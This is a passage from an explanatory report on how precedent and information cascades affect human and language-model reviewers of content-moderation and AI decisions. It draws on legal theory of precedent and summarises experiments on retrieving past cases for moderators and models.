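According to Bikhchandani and colleagues, the legal scholar Eric Talley has argued that cascades among courts require very restrictive conditions, partly because judges can pass on information through their written opinions. In the moderation example, Carol could remove the post and write, "I would have kept this, but I followed the two earlier rulings." Dan would then know her impression even though it didn't affect her ruling. If everyone recorded their impressions like this, the evidence would keep growing and the group would eventually reach the right answer.

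But reviewers would have to record what they noticed themselves, and a reviewer in a hurry may just repeat the reasons in the precedent. Partial disclosure may not be enough either. In one version of the model in the 2021 survey, each person sees all the earlier decisions and the previous person's private impression, yet wrong cascades still form and can last forever.

New evidence can also come from outside the chain. In their original paper, Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the effect of occasionally releasing an extra piece of public evidence, no better than one person's impression, which was right 75 per cent of the time. With no releases, the thousandth person was in a correct cascade 81 per cent of the time. An average of one release per thousand people raised this to 86 per cent, and ten raised it to 98 per cent. An organisation could get a similar effect by having independent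 auditors rule on a few cases and showing the results to all its reviewers. The auditors would have to decide without seeing the precedents, or they might join the cascade.

Some reviewers could also routinely decide cases without seeing precedents. The survey describes models in which a small and shrinking share of people, chosen at random, see nobody else's decisions, which is enough for the others to eventually reach the right answer. Economists call these people sacrificial lambs because they give up the benefit of everyone else's experience. In a review system, the users whose cases they decide also lose some of that benefit.

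Differences between cases also help. The basic cascade model treats every post as the same question, whereas a real reviewer may decide that a precedent doesn't fit the case and use her own judgment. Callander and Clark (2017), in *Precedent and Doctrine in a Complicated World*, model courts that have to learn about the facts and legal implications of each dispute while working out which doctrine should apply. Such a court can't simply copy past outcomes, because it has to decide what they imply for new facts. New facts can help the court notice a bad rule, but they also make it easier to misapply a good one.

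Appeals and overruling can correct a cascade more directly if someone reviews settled questions as well as disputed ones. Whoever overrules a precedent also has to find the rulings that copied it. Otherwise, the software could keep showing moderators the hundreds of rulings that copied Ann's, even after hers was declared wrong.

### Why an organisation might still stand by past rulings

Predictability has some value even when a ruling is imperfect. A shop that advertises on a platform can plan around a rule that is slightly too strict, but not around rulings that depend on which reviewer is working. Shadmehr, Shahshahani and Cameron include this value in their model in *Coordination and Innovation in Judiciaries*, where judges want to decide correctly and also to rule the same way as each other. They cite Justice Louis Brandeis, who thought that in most matters settling the law was more important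 than settling it correctly.

In the luggage example, if the precedents were only $10 too high, raising their weight from 0.76 to 0.9 would increase the expected squared error from 95 to about 105 but reduce the spread between reviewers from 23 to 4. An airline that cared about equal treatment might accept the extra error. Even reviewers who copied the precedents would have an error of 125, far below the 400 of reviewers working alone. But if the precedents were $40 too high, copying them would raise the error to 1,625, and the airline would overpay everyone, though predictably.

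In the judges' case, Shadmehr and colleagues find that the wish to agree leads judges to give prominent rulings more weight than the evidence in them deserves. Each judge knows that the others have seen the same ruling, so it is easy to converge on. As a result, judges may keep following an old rule even when they collectively know enough to see that it should change. A prominent judge can prompt the others to change it, as J. Skelly Wright did in 1970 with an opinion that let tenants fight eviction for unpaid rent by showing that the landlord had failed to keep the home habitable. State courts around the country adopted the rule, although the opinion didn't bind them.

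A prominent judge's opinion can also spread a mistake. In 2007 Richard Posner wrote an opinion holding that tracking a car with a GPS device was not a police "search" under the Fourth Amendment. Shadmehr and colleagues think the opinion helped lead most other courts to the same position, which the courts later reversed. In their model, the prominent judges who care most about getting the law right are also the most likely to keep quiet, because they expect others to overreact to an uncertain opinion. A senior reviewer could similarly keep an early ruling narrow, or leave it out of the case base, until she had seen more cases.

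Economists have also modelled binding precedent as a way of getting judges to take more care. Investigating a case properly takes a judge time and effort, while most of the benefit goes to other people. If her ruling will bind later courts, a mistake will do more damage, so a judge who cares about the outcome has more reason to investigate the early cases thoroughly. Binding precedent is worthwhile if this extra care does more good than the lasting mistakes do harm. The argument could well apply to a policy team that knows it is making a rule for thousands of posts, but it is much weaker for a contractor who has a minute per post and does not know which of her rulings other people will see.

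### Where reviewers of AI decisions differ from the models

The cascade model assumes that people's errors are independent, which makes independent judgment look almost infallible in large groups. But reviewers of AI decisions often share training and a rulebook, and they may all have seen the same AI verdict. They also get the cases the AI system was unsure about, and these may mislead most of them in the same way. If reviewers are right only 40 per cent of the time about a certain kind of post, adding more of them to a majority vote makes the wrong result more likely. Keeping reviewers independent is still useful, but usually less so than the model implies.

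People in the model also understand how a cascade works, which is why a little new evidence can change their minds. A real reviewer who mistook copied rulings for independent ones would need much stronger evidence to depart from them, so a mistaken cascade would be harder to break than the theory predicts.

Reviewers also don't usually see the whole history in order, because the software picks a few past cases for them. Choosing these cases at random wouldn't solve the problem. The survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues reports that wrong cascades can still form and last in models where each person sees only a random sample of earlier decisions. A search tool that kept returning the same few old cases could do more harm, since groups learn badly when everyone watches a small set of people who don't watch them back. Where software applies one ruling to every matching image, as with Meta's image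 banks, later reviewers may never form an impression at all.

The basic model also assumes that people gain nothing from agreeing with each other. That assumption fails if a company scores its reviewers on how often they match past rulings, because a reviewer who suspects that a precedent is wrong then loses marks for saying so. In their 1992 paper, Bikhchandani and colleagues distinguish cascades from conformity caused by penalties. This kind of conformity gets stronger as more people conform, and it doesn't give way to small amounts of new evidence.

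Finally, reviewers may see the results of some decisions but not others. The survey describes a setting where everyone can see how well past choices turned out, yet the group still settles on an option that works fairly well and never tries a better one. Reviewers of AI agents could easily do the same. If developers always refuse to let an agent delete old database tables, they never find out whether the deletions would have been safe, and every refusal becomes another precedent for refusing.

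## How a past case is judged similar enough to count

The basic cascade model assumes that every case raises the same question. In practice, somebody has to decide which past cases are similar enough to guide the new ruling. Judges argue over which facts mattered in the earlier case and why, while search software usually measures how similar the two texts are. These methods can select quite different precedents, so a reviewer who follows precedents faithfully could rule differently depending on which method found them.

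### What courts take from an earlier ruling

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, a judgment in a common-law country such as England or the United States has five parts: the facts, the disputed question of law, the reasoning, the ruling on that question, and the outcome for the parties. Later courts must follow the ruling, which lawyers call the ratio decidendi. Other remarks in the judgment (obiter dicta) don't bind anyone.

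The scope of a ruling is often unclear. In a famous case, a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle that contained a decomposing snail, and the court held the manufacturer liable although she had no contract with it. That ruling might cover drinks, everything people consume, or any product that can cause injury if carelessly made. Judges rarely state the ratio, the principle that decided the case, so later courts have to work it out from the reasoning.

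Most court cases create no precedent, because the parties agree on the law and dispute only what happened. The same is presumably true of many escalated decisions. If two moderators disagree about whether a photo shows a real gun or a toy, the answer won't help anyone judge the next photo.

A court that doesn't want to follow a precedent can distinguish it by adding an exception, but it can't replace the old rule with one it likes better. Suppose a court has ruled that a person who receives trust property as a gift, in breach of the trust, must give it back. A later court may let a recipient keep such a gift because she had relied on it, for instance by using it as security for a loan. The later court must keep all the conditions in the old ruling and add to them, and the narrower rule must still produce the same result in the old case.

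Common-law courts must follow a binding precedent even if they think it was wrong, unless they have the power to overrule it. In 1898 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that its own past decisions bound it, so only Parliament could correct its mistakes. In the Practice Statement of 1966, the Law Lords said they would still normally follow their earlier decisions but would depart from one when it seemed right. This change did not apply to lower courts. The Law Lords also promised to bear in mind that people had arranged contracts, property and taxes around the old rulings, and that the criminal law especially needed certainty.

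The Law Lords explicitly invoked the statement in only 21 cases before the Supreme Court replaced them in 2009. In one of these, they overruled a 1985 decision a year later because it had made a statute on criminal attempts almost useless. Lord Bridge, who had been in the majority in 1985, acknowledged the error. But Lord Reid once declined to overturn a decision from which he had dissented, because he thought certainty mattered more than correcting a wrong ruling.

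Courts in France and Louisiana give less weight to any single ruling. Under the doctrine of jurisprudence constante ("settled case law"), one decision is not binding, but a long series of decisions applying the same principle is highly persuasive. A review system using this approach would be less exposed to one bad early ruling, though cascades could still occur.

### Comparing cases by the reasons in them

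Everyday resemblance is a poor guide to which precedents apply. Bench-Capon (2017), in *HYPO'S legacy*, describes a line of cases in which courts treated a scaffold, a lift, a bottle of aerated water and a coffee urn as relevantly similar to a car because each had a hidden danger.

HYPO, a program that Kevin Ashley and Edwina Rissland built in the 1980s to generate arguments about trade secrets, compared cases on 13 legally important "dimensions", such as how many outsiders had learned the secret. Its case base held only 33 cases. *Compare and Contrast, A Test of Expertise* (Ashley and Rissland, 1987) shows how it handled a dispute in which Crown Industries accused Kawneer of copying a hydraulic device for opening doors. The program first argued for Kawneer, citing the Midland-Ross case, in which a company that had disclosed its secret to outsiders lost. It then answered for Crown that Midland-Ross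 had told 100 outsiders, far more than Crown had, and that Data General had won after telling 6,000. Its reply for Kawneer was that Data General's outsiders had agreed to keep the secret and Crown's hadn't.

HYPO compared precedents by what they shared with the new case, not by a single similarity score. It ranked one above another only if the first shared everything the second did and something more. It also looked for the best precedent for each side, because Ashley and Rissland thought reasoning from cases was adversarial and seldom produced one right answer.

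Ashley's later program CATO simplified dimensions into factors, each of which is either present or absent and always favours the same side. The philosopher John Horty used factors to work out exactly when a precedent leaves a court no choice. In his reason model, a ruling shows that the court considered its stated reason more important than all the opposing factors put together. Later courts may decide as they like as long as they don't contradict that ranking.

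For example, suppose Lena writes a post that contains a threat and names its target, which both favour removal. It is also satire, which favours keeping it. A reviewer keeps the post and gives satire as the reason. In symbols, the ruling establishes that:

> {threat, named target} < {satire}

Two more posts then arrive:

| Post | Factors for removal | Factors for keeping | What Lena's ruling requires |
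|---|---|---|---|
| Omar's | threat | satire | keep |
| Rita's | threat, named target, earlier violations | satire | reviewer may choose |

Lena's post stayed up because its satire outweighed a threat and a named target together. Satire must therefore also outweigh a threat alone, so Omar's reviewer has to keep his post. Rita's reviewer can distinguish Lena's case and remove Rita's post, because Rita has broken the rules before and nobody has yet weighed earlier violations against satire. But the reviewer must include those violations in her reason, since citing only the threat and the named target would contradict the ruling on Lena. Courts observe the same limit when they distinguish a precedent. Here, the rule "keep satire" becomes "keep satire unless the user has earlier violations", and Lena's post still stays up.

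The recorded reason also affects which later cases a precedent covers. Suppose Lena's post had a second factor in its favour, a very small audience, but the reviewer recorded satire as the only reason for keeping it. A similar post with a large audience would have to stay up, because satire was enough. If the reviewer had recorded no reason, nobody could tell whether satire would have been enough without the small audience. The precedent would then bind only when the case for keeping a post was at least as strong as it was for Lena's, and reviewers could remove the post with the large audience.

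### When the first ruling was wrong

Suppose Lena's post was a real threat with a joke added as cover, and that a panel of experts would have removed both her post and Omar's. The reason model would still require the reviewer to keep Omar's post, because it tests only whether rulings are consistent with each other, not whether they are right.

Distinguishing a new case from a bad ruling limits the damage but leaves the ruling in force. Rita's reviewer can avoid following the ruling on Lena because Rita's post has an extra factor, but a post just like Lena's will stay up until someone overrules that decision. Even then, the ruling on Omar, which followed Lena's, would still protect satirical threats.

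When cases are compared on many factors, reviewers may too easily find a difference that lets them set aside an earlier ruling. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) notes that 26 factors allow 2²⁶ combinations, or about 67 million, so a court can nearly always find some difference from a precedent. It proposes splitting each case into separate issues and applying precedents to one issue at a time. Each issue then has at most five elements and 32 combinations, and fewer than 150 precedents would settle them all. A platform could similarly ask reviewers "Is this a credible threat?" and "Is this satire?" separately, so that they couldn't use a user's earlier violations to justify ignoring a ruling about what counts as satire.

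### Case bases that contradict themselves

Real case bases contain conflicting rulings. Another reviewer, who hadn't seen the ruling on Lena, might remove a post by Sam that contained a threat and satire, and give the threat as the reason. The next post with both would then have to stay up under Lena's ruling and come down under Sam's. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives a legal example in which one precedent requires a win for the plaintiff and another requires a win for the defendant.

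When precedents conflict, courts can often choose between them by rank or date. *When Precedents Clash* (2024) adds both to the formal model, and does not treat a case as binding if a court has overruled it or decided it per incuriam, which roughly means in ignorance of the relevant law. But reviewers would need another method to choose between rulings that two moderators of equal rank made in the same week.

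Canavotto (2022), in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, adopts Horty's suggestion that a new decision must not add contradictions to those already in the case base. Canavotto proves that at least one decision always meets this condition, however many contradictions the case base contains. Under this condition, a reviewer cannot make a decision that some precedent contradicts and no precedent supports. A precedent supports a decision if it had the same result in a case no stronger than the new one.

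A contradictory case base can still settle some cases. With both Lena's and Sam's cases on file, a reviewer may either keep or remove another satirical threat, since each choice has a precedent. But Rita's reviewer, who could choose freely when only Lena's ruling existed, now has to remove her post. In Sam's case, the threat outweighed the satire, and Rita's other factors only strengthen the case for removal. Lena's ruling doesn't support keeping Rita's post, because Lena, unlike Rita, had no earlier violations.

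When the precedents allow either outcome, Canavotto suggests choosing the decision that fewer precedents contradict, provided at least as many support it as support the alternative. If the reviewer is considering a satirical threat and Omar's case is also on file, the rule favors keeping it, by two precedents to one. But Omar's reviewer was only following the ruling on Lena, so each side has just one independent judgment.

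In *The Result Model under Inconsistent Knowledge*, Morello, Ciabattoni and Gray (2025) tested several ways of handling contradictions between precedents, using 201 court rulings on whether American police had grounds to prolong a roadside stop to look for drugs. Some courts found reasonable suspicion from the contents of the car alone, while others did not find it even with that evidence and more. A method that gave an answer only when all the applicable precedents agreed decided 69 per cent of cases. Counting precedents on each side decided 83 per cent. The researchers' own method decided 86 per cent by dropping duplicates, keeping only the strongest precedent in each chain of similar ones, and giving more weight to precedents that other courts had tended to agree with.

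The more careful weighting barely improved the predictions. It scored 0.754, against 0.751 for simple counting, on a scale from 0 to 1 that counts both outcomes equally, with undecided cases filled in as wins for the prosecution. Its main advantage was that it used an average of 2.5 precedents per decision, compared with 6.1 for an alternative that also learned from past agreement. The smaller set would be easier for a busy reviewer to check. Morello and colleagues were also predicting what courts decided, rather than what they should have decided.

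### Finding cases by text embedding

Using factors means someone has to label every case, which is slow, though language models could now do much of the labelling. Text embedding avoids the labelling. A model turns each case into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The software does the same with the new case and shows the reviewer the stored cases with the closest vectors. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. If the vectors had only two numbers each, cases at (3, 4) and (4, 3) would have a similarity of (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5), or 0.96 out of a maximum of 1.

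Older search methods match words, giving more weight to rare ones. Embeddings can also match phrases with similar meanings, such as "I'll kill you" and "you're dead", but they can fail to capture the fact that decides the case. A joke between friends and a real threat may use the same words. Rita's earlier violations don't appear in her post, so an embedding of its text can't reflect them.

In tests on Indian legal documents, *A Study of Prior Case Retrieval Using Lexical, Semantic, and Rhetorical Role* (2026) found that cases could involve the same statutes or even the same facts without being relevant precedents. Comparing only particular parts of the judgments, such as facts with facts, did no better than matching words across the full text. Combining embeddings with word matching beat either method alone on the test's official measure. Later stages of the search couldn't recover relevant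 cases that the first stage had missed. Similarly, a reviewer who can reject a bad precedent on her screen still can't consider a good one that the search didn't show her.

Training an embedding model helps if somebody has already matched cases correctly. *CaseFacts* (2026) trained models on legal claims paired with the U.S. Supreme Court cases that settle them, and this consistently made the right case more likely to rank first. Another approach is to add the reasons for a decision to the case text before embedding it. *ReaKase-8B* (2025) uses a language model to extract the key parts of each case and write out its legal reasoning. This brings embedding closer to the factor-based method, but if a moderator left no reasons, the language model would have to guess them.

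It is also unclear what a search tool should count as a correct match. *UK-PRBENCH* (2026) tests whether software can find the paragraph that a British judge cited, which rewards it for reproducing judges' citing habits. Czech courts have few rules about what makes two cases similar, so *Retrieving Semantically Similar Decisions under Noisy Institutional Labels* (2025) gave partial credit based on the official keywords two Constitutional Court decisions shared, with rarer keywords counting for more. A moderation team would probably have neither citations nor keywords to test against.

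Even a search tool that scores well on such tests can mislead a reviewer. Suppose the four closest matches to a new post are copies of the same joke, with similarities of 0.95 to 0.97, all of which reviewers kept. The fifth, at 0.91, used the joke to threaten a real teacher, and reviewers removed it. If the software shows four cases, the reviewer sees four rulings to keep and does not see the removal. The software could group near-duplicates and look for the closest case on each side, as HYPO did. But showing one case on each side would make a question look evenly balanced even if fifty reviewers had independently ruled one way and only one the other. Designers must also choose how many cases to show, which researchers have tested with moderators.

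A past ruling can also become outdated when the policy changes. If the platform bans satirical threats against named people in June, Lena's post from March will be just as similar to a new post as it was before, even though the ruling on it may no longer apply. The software needs to record which rule each ruling depended on, and which version of the rules was in force, so that it can leave out rulings that no longer apply. Discarding every old ruling after each revision would remove many that are still valid.

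Finally, the case base may contain only escalated cases. Suppose an AI system screens 1,000 threatening posts, removes 900 and sends the 100 doubtful ones to reviewers, who keep 60. The case base shows that reviewers kept 60 per cent of threatening posts, although the platform kept only 6 per cent of them. The 60 per cent figure is the right comparison for a reviewer with another doubtful case, but it becomes misleading if the company starts sending clearer cases to reviewers or uses the rulings to retrain the AI system. And if users can appeal removals but nobody can appeal a decision to leave a post up, threats that the system wrongly allowed may never enter the case base.

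### Precedent as a way of aligning AI

Some researchers want AI systems themselves to learn from precedents. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, argues that training a model to respect human values resembles constraining a judge. The model and the judge both have to apply general principles to situations nobody foresaw, with past examples to guide them. The essay appeared in May 2026, but Caputo wrote most of it in the spring of 2024.

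Caputo compares aligning AI models through written principles with aligning them through decided cases. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, an AI grades a model's answers against a written list of principles. If a principle is as vague as doing what is good for humanity, the AI fills in the meaning from its training data, and people may not discover that meaning until they see how the model behaves. A collection of decided cases can show what a principle requires in particular situations, and people may agree about a case even when they can't agree on a principle.

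A team at the University of Washington started building such a collection from questions on the Reddit forum r/legaladvice and existing case studies. Legal experts compared possible AI responses to each question, ranging from a policy warning to a specific answer, and explained what would change their minds. In a question about a mobile game company, for example, it could matter that many of the users were children. A language model then changed those details to create new cases, and members of the public judged them and the AI's responses to them.

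When Caputo wrote the essay, nobody had yet used this method to train a language model, so Caputo argues for it without showing that it works. (Caputo has since begun working with the Washington team.) The variations could also help human reviewers. An organisation could take a real escalated case, change one fact at a time and have a panel rule on each version. This would fill some of the gaps in a case base that contains only escalated cases.

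Caputo also mentions that jurisprudence constante might be worth exploring for AI, and raises a concern that uniform feedback could miss unusual cases. A single AI model giving all the feedback would probably apply a principle more uniformly than many human reviewers would. But people with different backgrounds read the same words differently, and that variety may help the system cover such cases.

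### Objections to the comparison with courts

Reviewers often give no reasons. A moderation log may record only the post and the outcome, which leaves out most of what a later court would look for in a judgment. Reviewers could choose a factor from a short menu, which would take seconds and would be enough for the reason model. But the menu would have to include their actual reason, and a hurried reviewer might tick the first plausible one.

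Reviewers also usually decide without hearing any argument. In court, if one lawyer cites a misleading precedent, the opposing lawyer has an incentive to show how it differs from the current case and find a better one. A moderator working alone with four search results has nobody to do this. Software could do part of it by presenting the strongest opposing case, as HYPO did in 1987, but it would miss any argument that depended on facts outside its files.

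Reviewers also have no higher court, which is harder to make up for. An appeal court can correct a lower court's mistake and bind every court below it, but two reviewers who disagree often have equal authority. If either can overrule the other, the losing side can reverse the decision the next day. If neither can, both rulings stay in the case base. A company can give a senior panel the final say, but the panel then needs a way to correct its own mistakes. The House of Lords adopted one only in 1966, when it said it could depart from its own earlier decisions.

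## Experiments that give precedents to content moderators and language models

A moderator who gets precedents as a list of search results has no opposing lawyer and often no higher court, so the value of the precedents depends on how she uses them. *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2025) compared people working from past cases with people working from written rules. Past cases led to much better results in most groups, but only when software turned the cases into a ruling. Most newer experiments give precedents to language models instead of people, who may respond differently.

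### Deriving a ruling from past cases

Chen and Zhang recruited 35 Reddit users and 60 crowd workers. The Reddit users decided whether to keep or remove comments from r/Games, r/Coronavirus or r/AmItheAsshole, a forum where people ask strangers to judge their disputes. The crowd workers rated the toxicity of social media posts on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers separated workers who had been targets of toxic posts from those who had only seen them, because this experience affects ratings. With the three subreddits, this made five groups, each with its own standard for a correct answer.

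Some participants in each group saw the forum's published rules or a list of toxicity guidelines, ticked any that applied and gave a ruling. The others saw the 15 past cases whose text embeddings were closest to the new case's, with the decision in each, and ticked the ones that applied. The software then took the most common decision among the ticked cases as the ruling.

Suppose the new comment advertises a chat group for a video game. A participant marks five past cases as precedents. Moderators removed the comment in four of them and kept it in one. The software records "remove", even if the participant would have kept the new comment. If the marked cases are evenly split, the software records the decision from the marked case most similar to the new comment.

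Chen and Zhang ran the same comparison with a language model, GPT-4 Turbo. It judged separately whether each of the 15 cases was relevant, and the software counted the decisions as before. This table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with using written rules:

| Group | People, binding precedents | People, advisory precedents | Language model, binding precedents |
|---|---|---|---|
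| Toxicity, seen but not targeted | +16.7 | not significant | +23.6 |
| Toxicity, seen and targeted | +19.1 | not significant | +20.8 |
| r/Coronavirus | +23.3 | not significant | +23.9 |
| r/Games | +16.0 | not significant | +32.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | +3.3 (not significant) | +20.0 | +10.6 (not significant) |

### When people can ignore the precedents

The advisory results come from the same participants and cases. After marking the precedents, each participant also gave their own final ruling, which didn't have to follow the precedents. In four groups, these rulings were not significantly more accurate than those of people who had only the written rules.

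A tool that only displays similar past cases works like the advisory version, so the study gives little reason to expect it to beat a good rulebook. Conditions in the experiment were probably more favorable to precedents than those in a real queue. Participants had to consider whether each case applied before ruling, whereas a moderator with a minute per post could ignore the list.

One possible explanation is that participants recognised the relevant cases but ruled by their own standards. Someone might agree that four deleted adverts resemble the new one and still think that deleting harmless adverts is silly. That person's ruling would then depart from the forum's stricter standard, which the software's count preserves. Chen and Zhang didn't test this explanation.

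In r/AmItheAsshole, the advisory rulings were about 17 points more accurate than the binding ones. Chen and Zhang suggest that the forum was unusual because its moderators were lenient about doubtful comments, including stories they suspected were made up. That might explain why binding precedents helped less there, but it doesn't explain why participants did so much better when they ruled for themselves.

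The difference between binding and advisory precedents is less certain than it looks in the table. Chen and Zhang compared each version with the rules, not with the other version, and there may be a real benefit even where a result isn't significant. The samples were also small, with participants judging 10 comments from r/Coronavirus, 20 from r/Games and 30 from r/AmItheAsshole. Testing five groups separately also makes a chance result more likely. After a standard correction for this, Holm's method, at most one of the four gains for people would remain significant, but all four of the language model's gains would.

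"Binding" also has a different meaning here than in court. A participant had more freedom than a judge because she could leave out any case she disliked without giving a reason. But if she marked no cases, the software copied the decision from the most similar one, even when the comment was unusual, whereas a judge who finds no applicable precedent can decide the question afresh.

As a compromise, an organisation could have its software work out which ruling the reviewer's chosen precedents imply and ask her for a reason if she rules differently. She would keep the final say, and her reasons would help later reviewers distinguish the cases. However, she might follow a bad precedent just to avoid typing an explanation.

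### What counted as correct

For the Reddit comments, Chen and Zhang counted a ruling as correct if it matched what the forum's moderators had done. The precedents came from the same moderation records. The experiment therefore tested how well precedents help people reproduce a community's decisions, and it couldn't detect a mistake the community kept making.

If the moderators of r/Games had wrongly removed every comment that quoted an insult to complain about it, all the precedents for such comments would be removals. A participant who followed the precedents would score 100 per cent on these comments, and one who correctly kept them would score zero.

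This is less of a problem for the toxicity ratings, where the correct answer was the group's average rating, rounded to a whole number. The group's own ratings are a reasonable standard for predicting how offensive it finds a post, but they are only one consideration in deciding whether a platform should remove the post.

Past moderation decisions are also an unreliable standard even without a shared mistake. In the two Reddit audits described earlier, moderators' fresh rulings differed from the forum's original action in more than a quarter of cases. Chen and Zhang may have counted as wrong some rulings that the moderators would have made on another day.

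Chen and Zhang measured how often participants matched the community. Better matching would usually make participants agree with each other more often too, but the study gives no direct figure for that agreement. It also recruited people who visited the forums rather than selecting experienced moderators. Experienced moderators may learn less from past cases than a new contractor reviewing posts from an unfamiliar community, because they already know how their forum tends to rule.

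### How many past cases to use

Chen and Zhang also estimated how accuracy would change with 1, 3, 5 or 10 past cases instead of 15. No number worked best everywhere. Accuracy levelled off at about three cases for the crowd workers who had only seen toxic posts and about five for r/Coronavirus, but was still rising at ten for r/Games. Results with one or three cases were erratic because a small change in the search could remove the only useful precedent.

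For the binding version, these figures are simulated. Participants always saw all 15 cases, and the researchers then dropped any marked case that a shorter list would have left out. Someone shown only three cases might read them more carefully, or might give them too much weight with nothing to compare them to. A designer can safely conclude that one precedent is a risky basis for a ruling, but not that reviewers should read 15.

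### Language models that retrieve precedents

In October 2026, Mazzoni and Failla tested two System One Models, Jev and Laya, in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*. System One Models read ordinary text, as a language model does, but return a choice or a probability instead of writing an answer. Each model received the full list of rules, either alone or with five similar past cases, and had to choose the rule that a post broke or indicate that it broke none.

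| Percentage of exact answers correct | Jev, rules only | Jev, rules and precedents | Laya, rules only | Laya, rules and precedents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, six largest forums | 52.7 | 65.1 | 38.1 | 36.7 |
| Reddit, main test set | 48.4 | 53.6 | 35.8 | 37.1 |
| Facebook's hate-speech policy | 29.4 | 51.6 | 6.2 | 15.5 |

Precedents clearly helped Jev, but on the main Reddit test they moved it from just below 50 per cent to just above it. A model that always answered "no rules broken" would score 50 per cent, because half of the Reddit comments broke no rule. Laya stayed well below that score.

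Laya's results on offensive posts show that precedents can change a model's rulings without improving its judgment. Across 14,046 tweets, Laya without precedents scored an offensive tweet higher than an inoffensive one about 80 per cent of the time. With five labelled precedents, this fell to about 70 per cent, and Laya classified many more tweets as offensive. Jev improved slightly on the same test, from 79 to 82 per cent.

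Mazzoni and Failla also replaced the names of Facebook's policies in the precedents with arbitrary codes. A code might stand for "dehumanising comparison" or "call for exclusion", for example. Jev gave the exact answer 52.5 per cent of the time with the codes and 50.9 per cent with the real names. Laya also did slightly better with the codes. The models could apparently do most of the task by finding a similar past case and copying its label, without using the label's meaning.

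These meaningless codes differ from the random verdicts given to the AI judges in the experiment described earlier. Each policy always had the same code, so the precedents still showed how similar posts had been classified. The control shows that the models didn't need meaningful policy names, but they might have done worse with random outcomes.

In another comparison, Jev could choose only "no rules broken" or a rule that appeared in the retrieved cases. On the main Reddit test, its overall score rose to 58.3 per cent, but it identified the broken rule in only 26.5 per cent of violations, compared with 43.9 per cent when it had both precedents and the complete list of rules. The retrieved cases included the right rule for about half of civility violations but only 12 per cent of forbidden reposts. A screen that offered human reviewers only the rules cited in similar cases could also hide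 the right answer.

Precedents can also affect which cases reach a person. With precedents, Jev reported at least 80 per cent confidence on 71.9 per cent of posts from the social network Bluesky, and it was right about 94.3 per cent of those. A platform could let the model decide these posts and send the rest to reviewers. But if bad precedents made the model confidently wrong, the affected posts would never reach reviewers. Mazzoni and Failla acknowledge that retrieved precedents may reproduce past inconsistency and bias.

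### Turning similar cases into rules

Developers can train a model to reason from past cases instead of showing it those cases when it makes a decision. In *CHAIRO*, Lu, Mou and Wu (2026) first found similar labelled posts for each post in a training set. They trained a small model to produce comparable cases of its own, had a larger model work out a rule from those cases, and then trained the small model again on the cases, rules and reasoning. For each new post, the finished model writes a rule and an analogy before giving its verdict. The model may have made up the analogy, so a reviewer couldn't treat it as a record of a real ruling.

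The full method scored 89.2 on F1, a measure out of 100 that penalises both missed violations and false alarms. With random examples instead of similar ones in the first stage, it scored 86.9, so similarity helped only slightly. On another dataset, retrieving 32 similar examples raised the original model's score only from 52.9 to 54.7, whereas the full method reached 68.0. Retrieval also lowered the original model's score for recognising hate speech from 67.2 to 62.3.

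Three annotators with moderation experience compared 100 pairs of rules and preferred those derived from analogies to those derived from a single post 85 per cent of the time. Nobody in the study used the rules to decide cases, so Lu and colleagues can't say whether the rules would make moderators more accurate or more consistent. A platform could test this fairly easily by giving moderators rules drawn from its own rulings.

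### Following the outcome or comparing the facts

The facts and outcome of a precedent can influence a decision in opposite directions. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, gave language models a written policy, three past cases and a new request for a refund, repair or insurance payment. To separate the two effects, they changed the recorded decisions while keeping the facts the same, or changed the facts.

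In one request, a customer wanted a refund for a computer game after an update removed its advertised co-operative mode. The customer had played for three hours, and the policy guaranteed refunds only for less than two hours of play. Given three similar past cases marked "deny", DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused the refund in all six attempts. When the researchers changed only those three labels to "approve", it granted the refund in all six, and one of its explanations cited the past cases.

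Across 65 close calls under nine real companies' and agencies' policies, DeepSeek approved this percentage of requests:

| Recorded decisions | Facts supported approval | Facts supported denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 44.1 | 73.6 |
| None shown | 33.1 | 59.2 |
| Deny | 5.6 | 28.7 |

Changing the labels from "deny" to "approve" raised approvals by about 42 points on average. But without labels, the model approved the new request less often when shown cases that deserved approval than when shown cases that deserved denial. The new request may have looked weak beside stronger ones. For example, a customer who had played for three hours might look worse next to three customers who had each played for less than two.

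Three people used the written policies to judge 40 of the requests, to check whether the effect of the facts was a sensible correction that mainly applied to requests that should be denied. The effect was about the same on requests they would approve as on those they would deny, so the facts often moved the model away from the human answer.

Even correctly labelled precedents made DeepSeek stricter, whether they were approvals or denials. It approved 55.1 per cent of requests when shown no precedents, 44.1 per cent after three correct approvals and 28.7 per cent after three correct denials.

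The labels had the largest effect when the past cases were near-copies of the new request. When the past cases were near-copies of a different request under the same policy, the labels' effect fell from about 43 points to 9, while the effect of the facts remained. Labels also had little effect on requests that the model consistently denied without precedents. Escalated decisions are often close calls, and a search tool looks for near-copies, so an AI reviewer might follow old outcomes most strongly in the cases a company sends for review.

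Yao and colleagues tried to reduce the effect of wrong precedents by having a model decide each past case again before showing it. When a quarter of the stored labels were wrong at random, using them without rechecking shifted decisions towards the errors by about 18 points. When the errors were in the cases the search ranked highest, the shift was about 40 points. Rechecking reduced these shifts to less than 10 points, but the checkers made mistakes too. On the researchers' planned measure, which counted those mistakes, the improvement was 31 to 50 per cent, short of their 70 per cent goal.

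A correct ruling can also mislead a model about the next case. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) studies models that act as guards, deciding which items in a queue to release. A single correct release was enough to make most of the affected models more likely to release a restricted item that looked similar. Writing each item's status wherever the item appeared removed at least 87 per cent of the effect in every model the researchers tested this on. A screen for human reviewers could similarly put the deciding facts beside each precedent, though people may not respond as strongly.

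### Similar examples alongside an AI's advice

Some experiments on explaining AI advice have shown people similar past cases. The researchers usually present the model's prediction with a few examples from its training data, to help the person judge whether to trust the prediction. Unlike precedents, these examples have labels that are supposed to be the right answers, not just an earlier reviewer's decisions.

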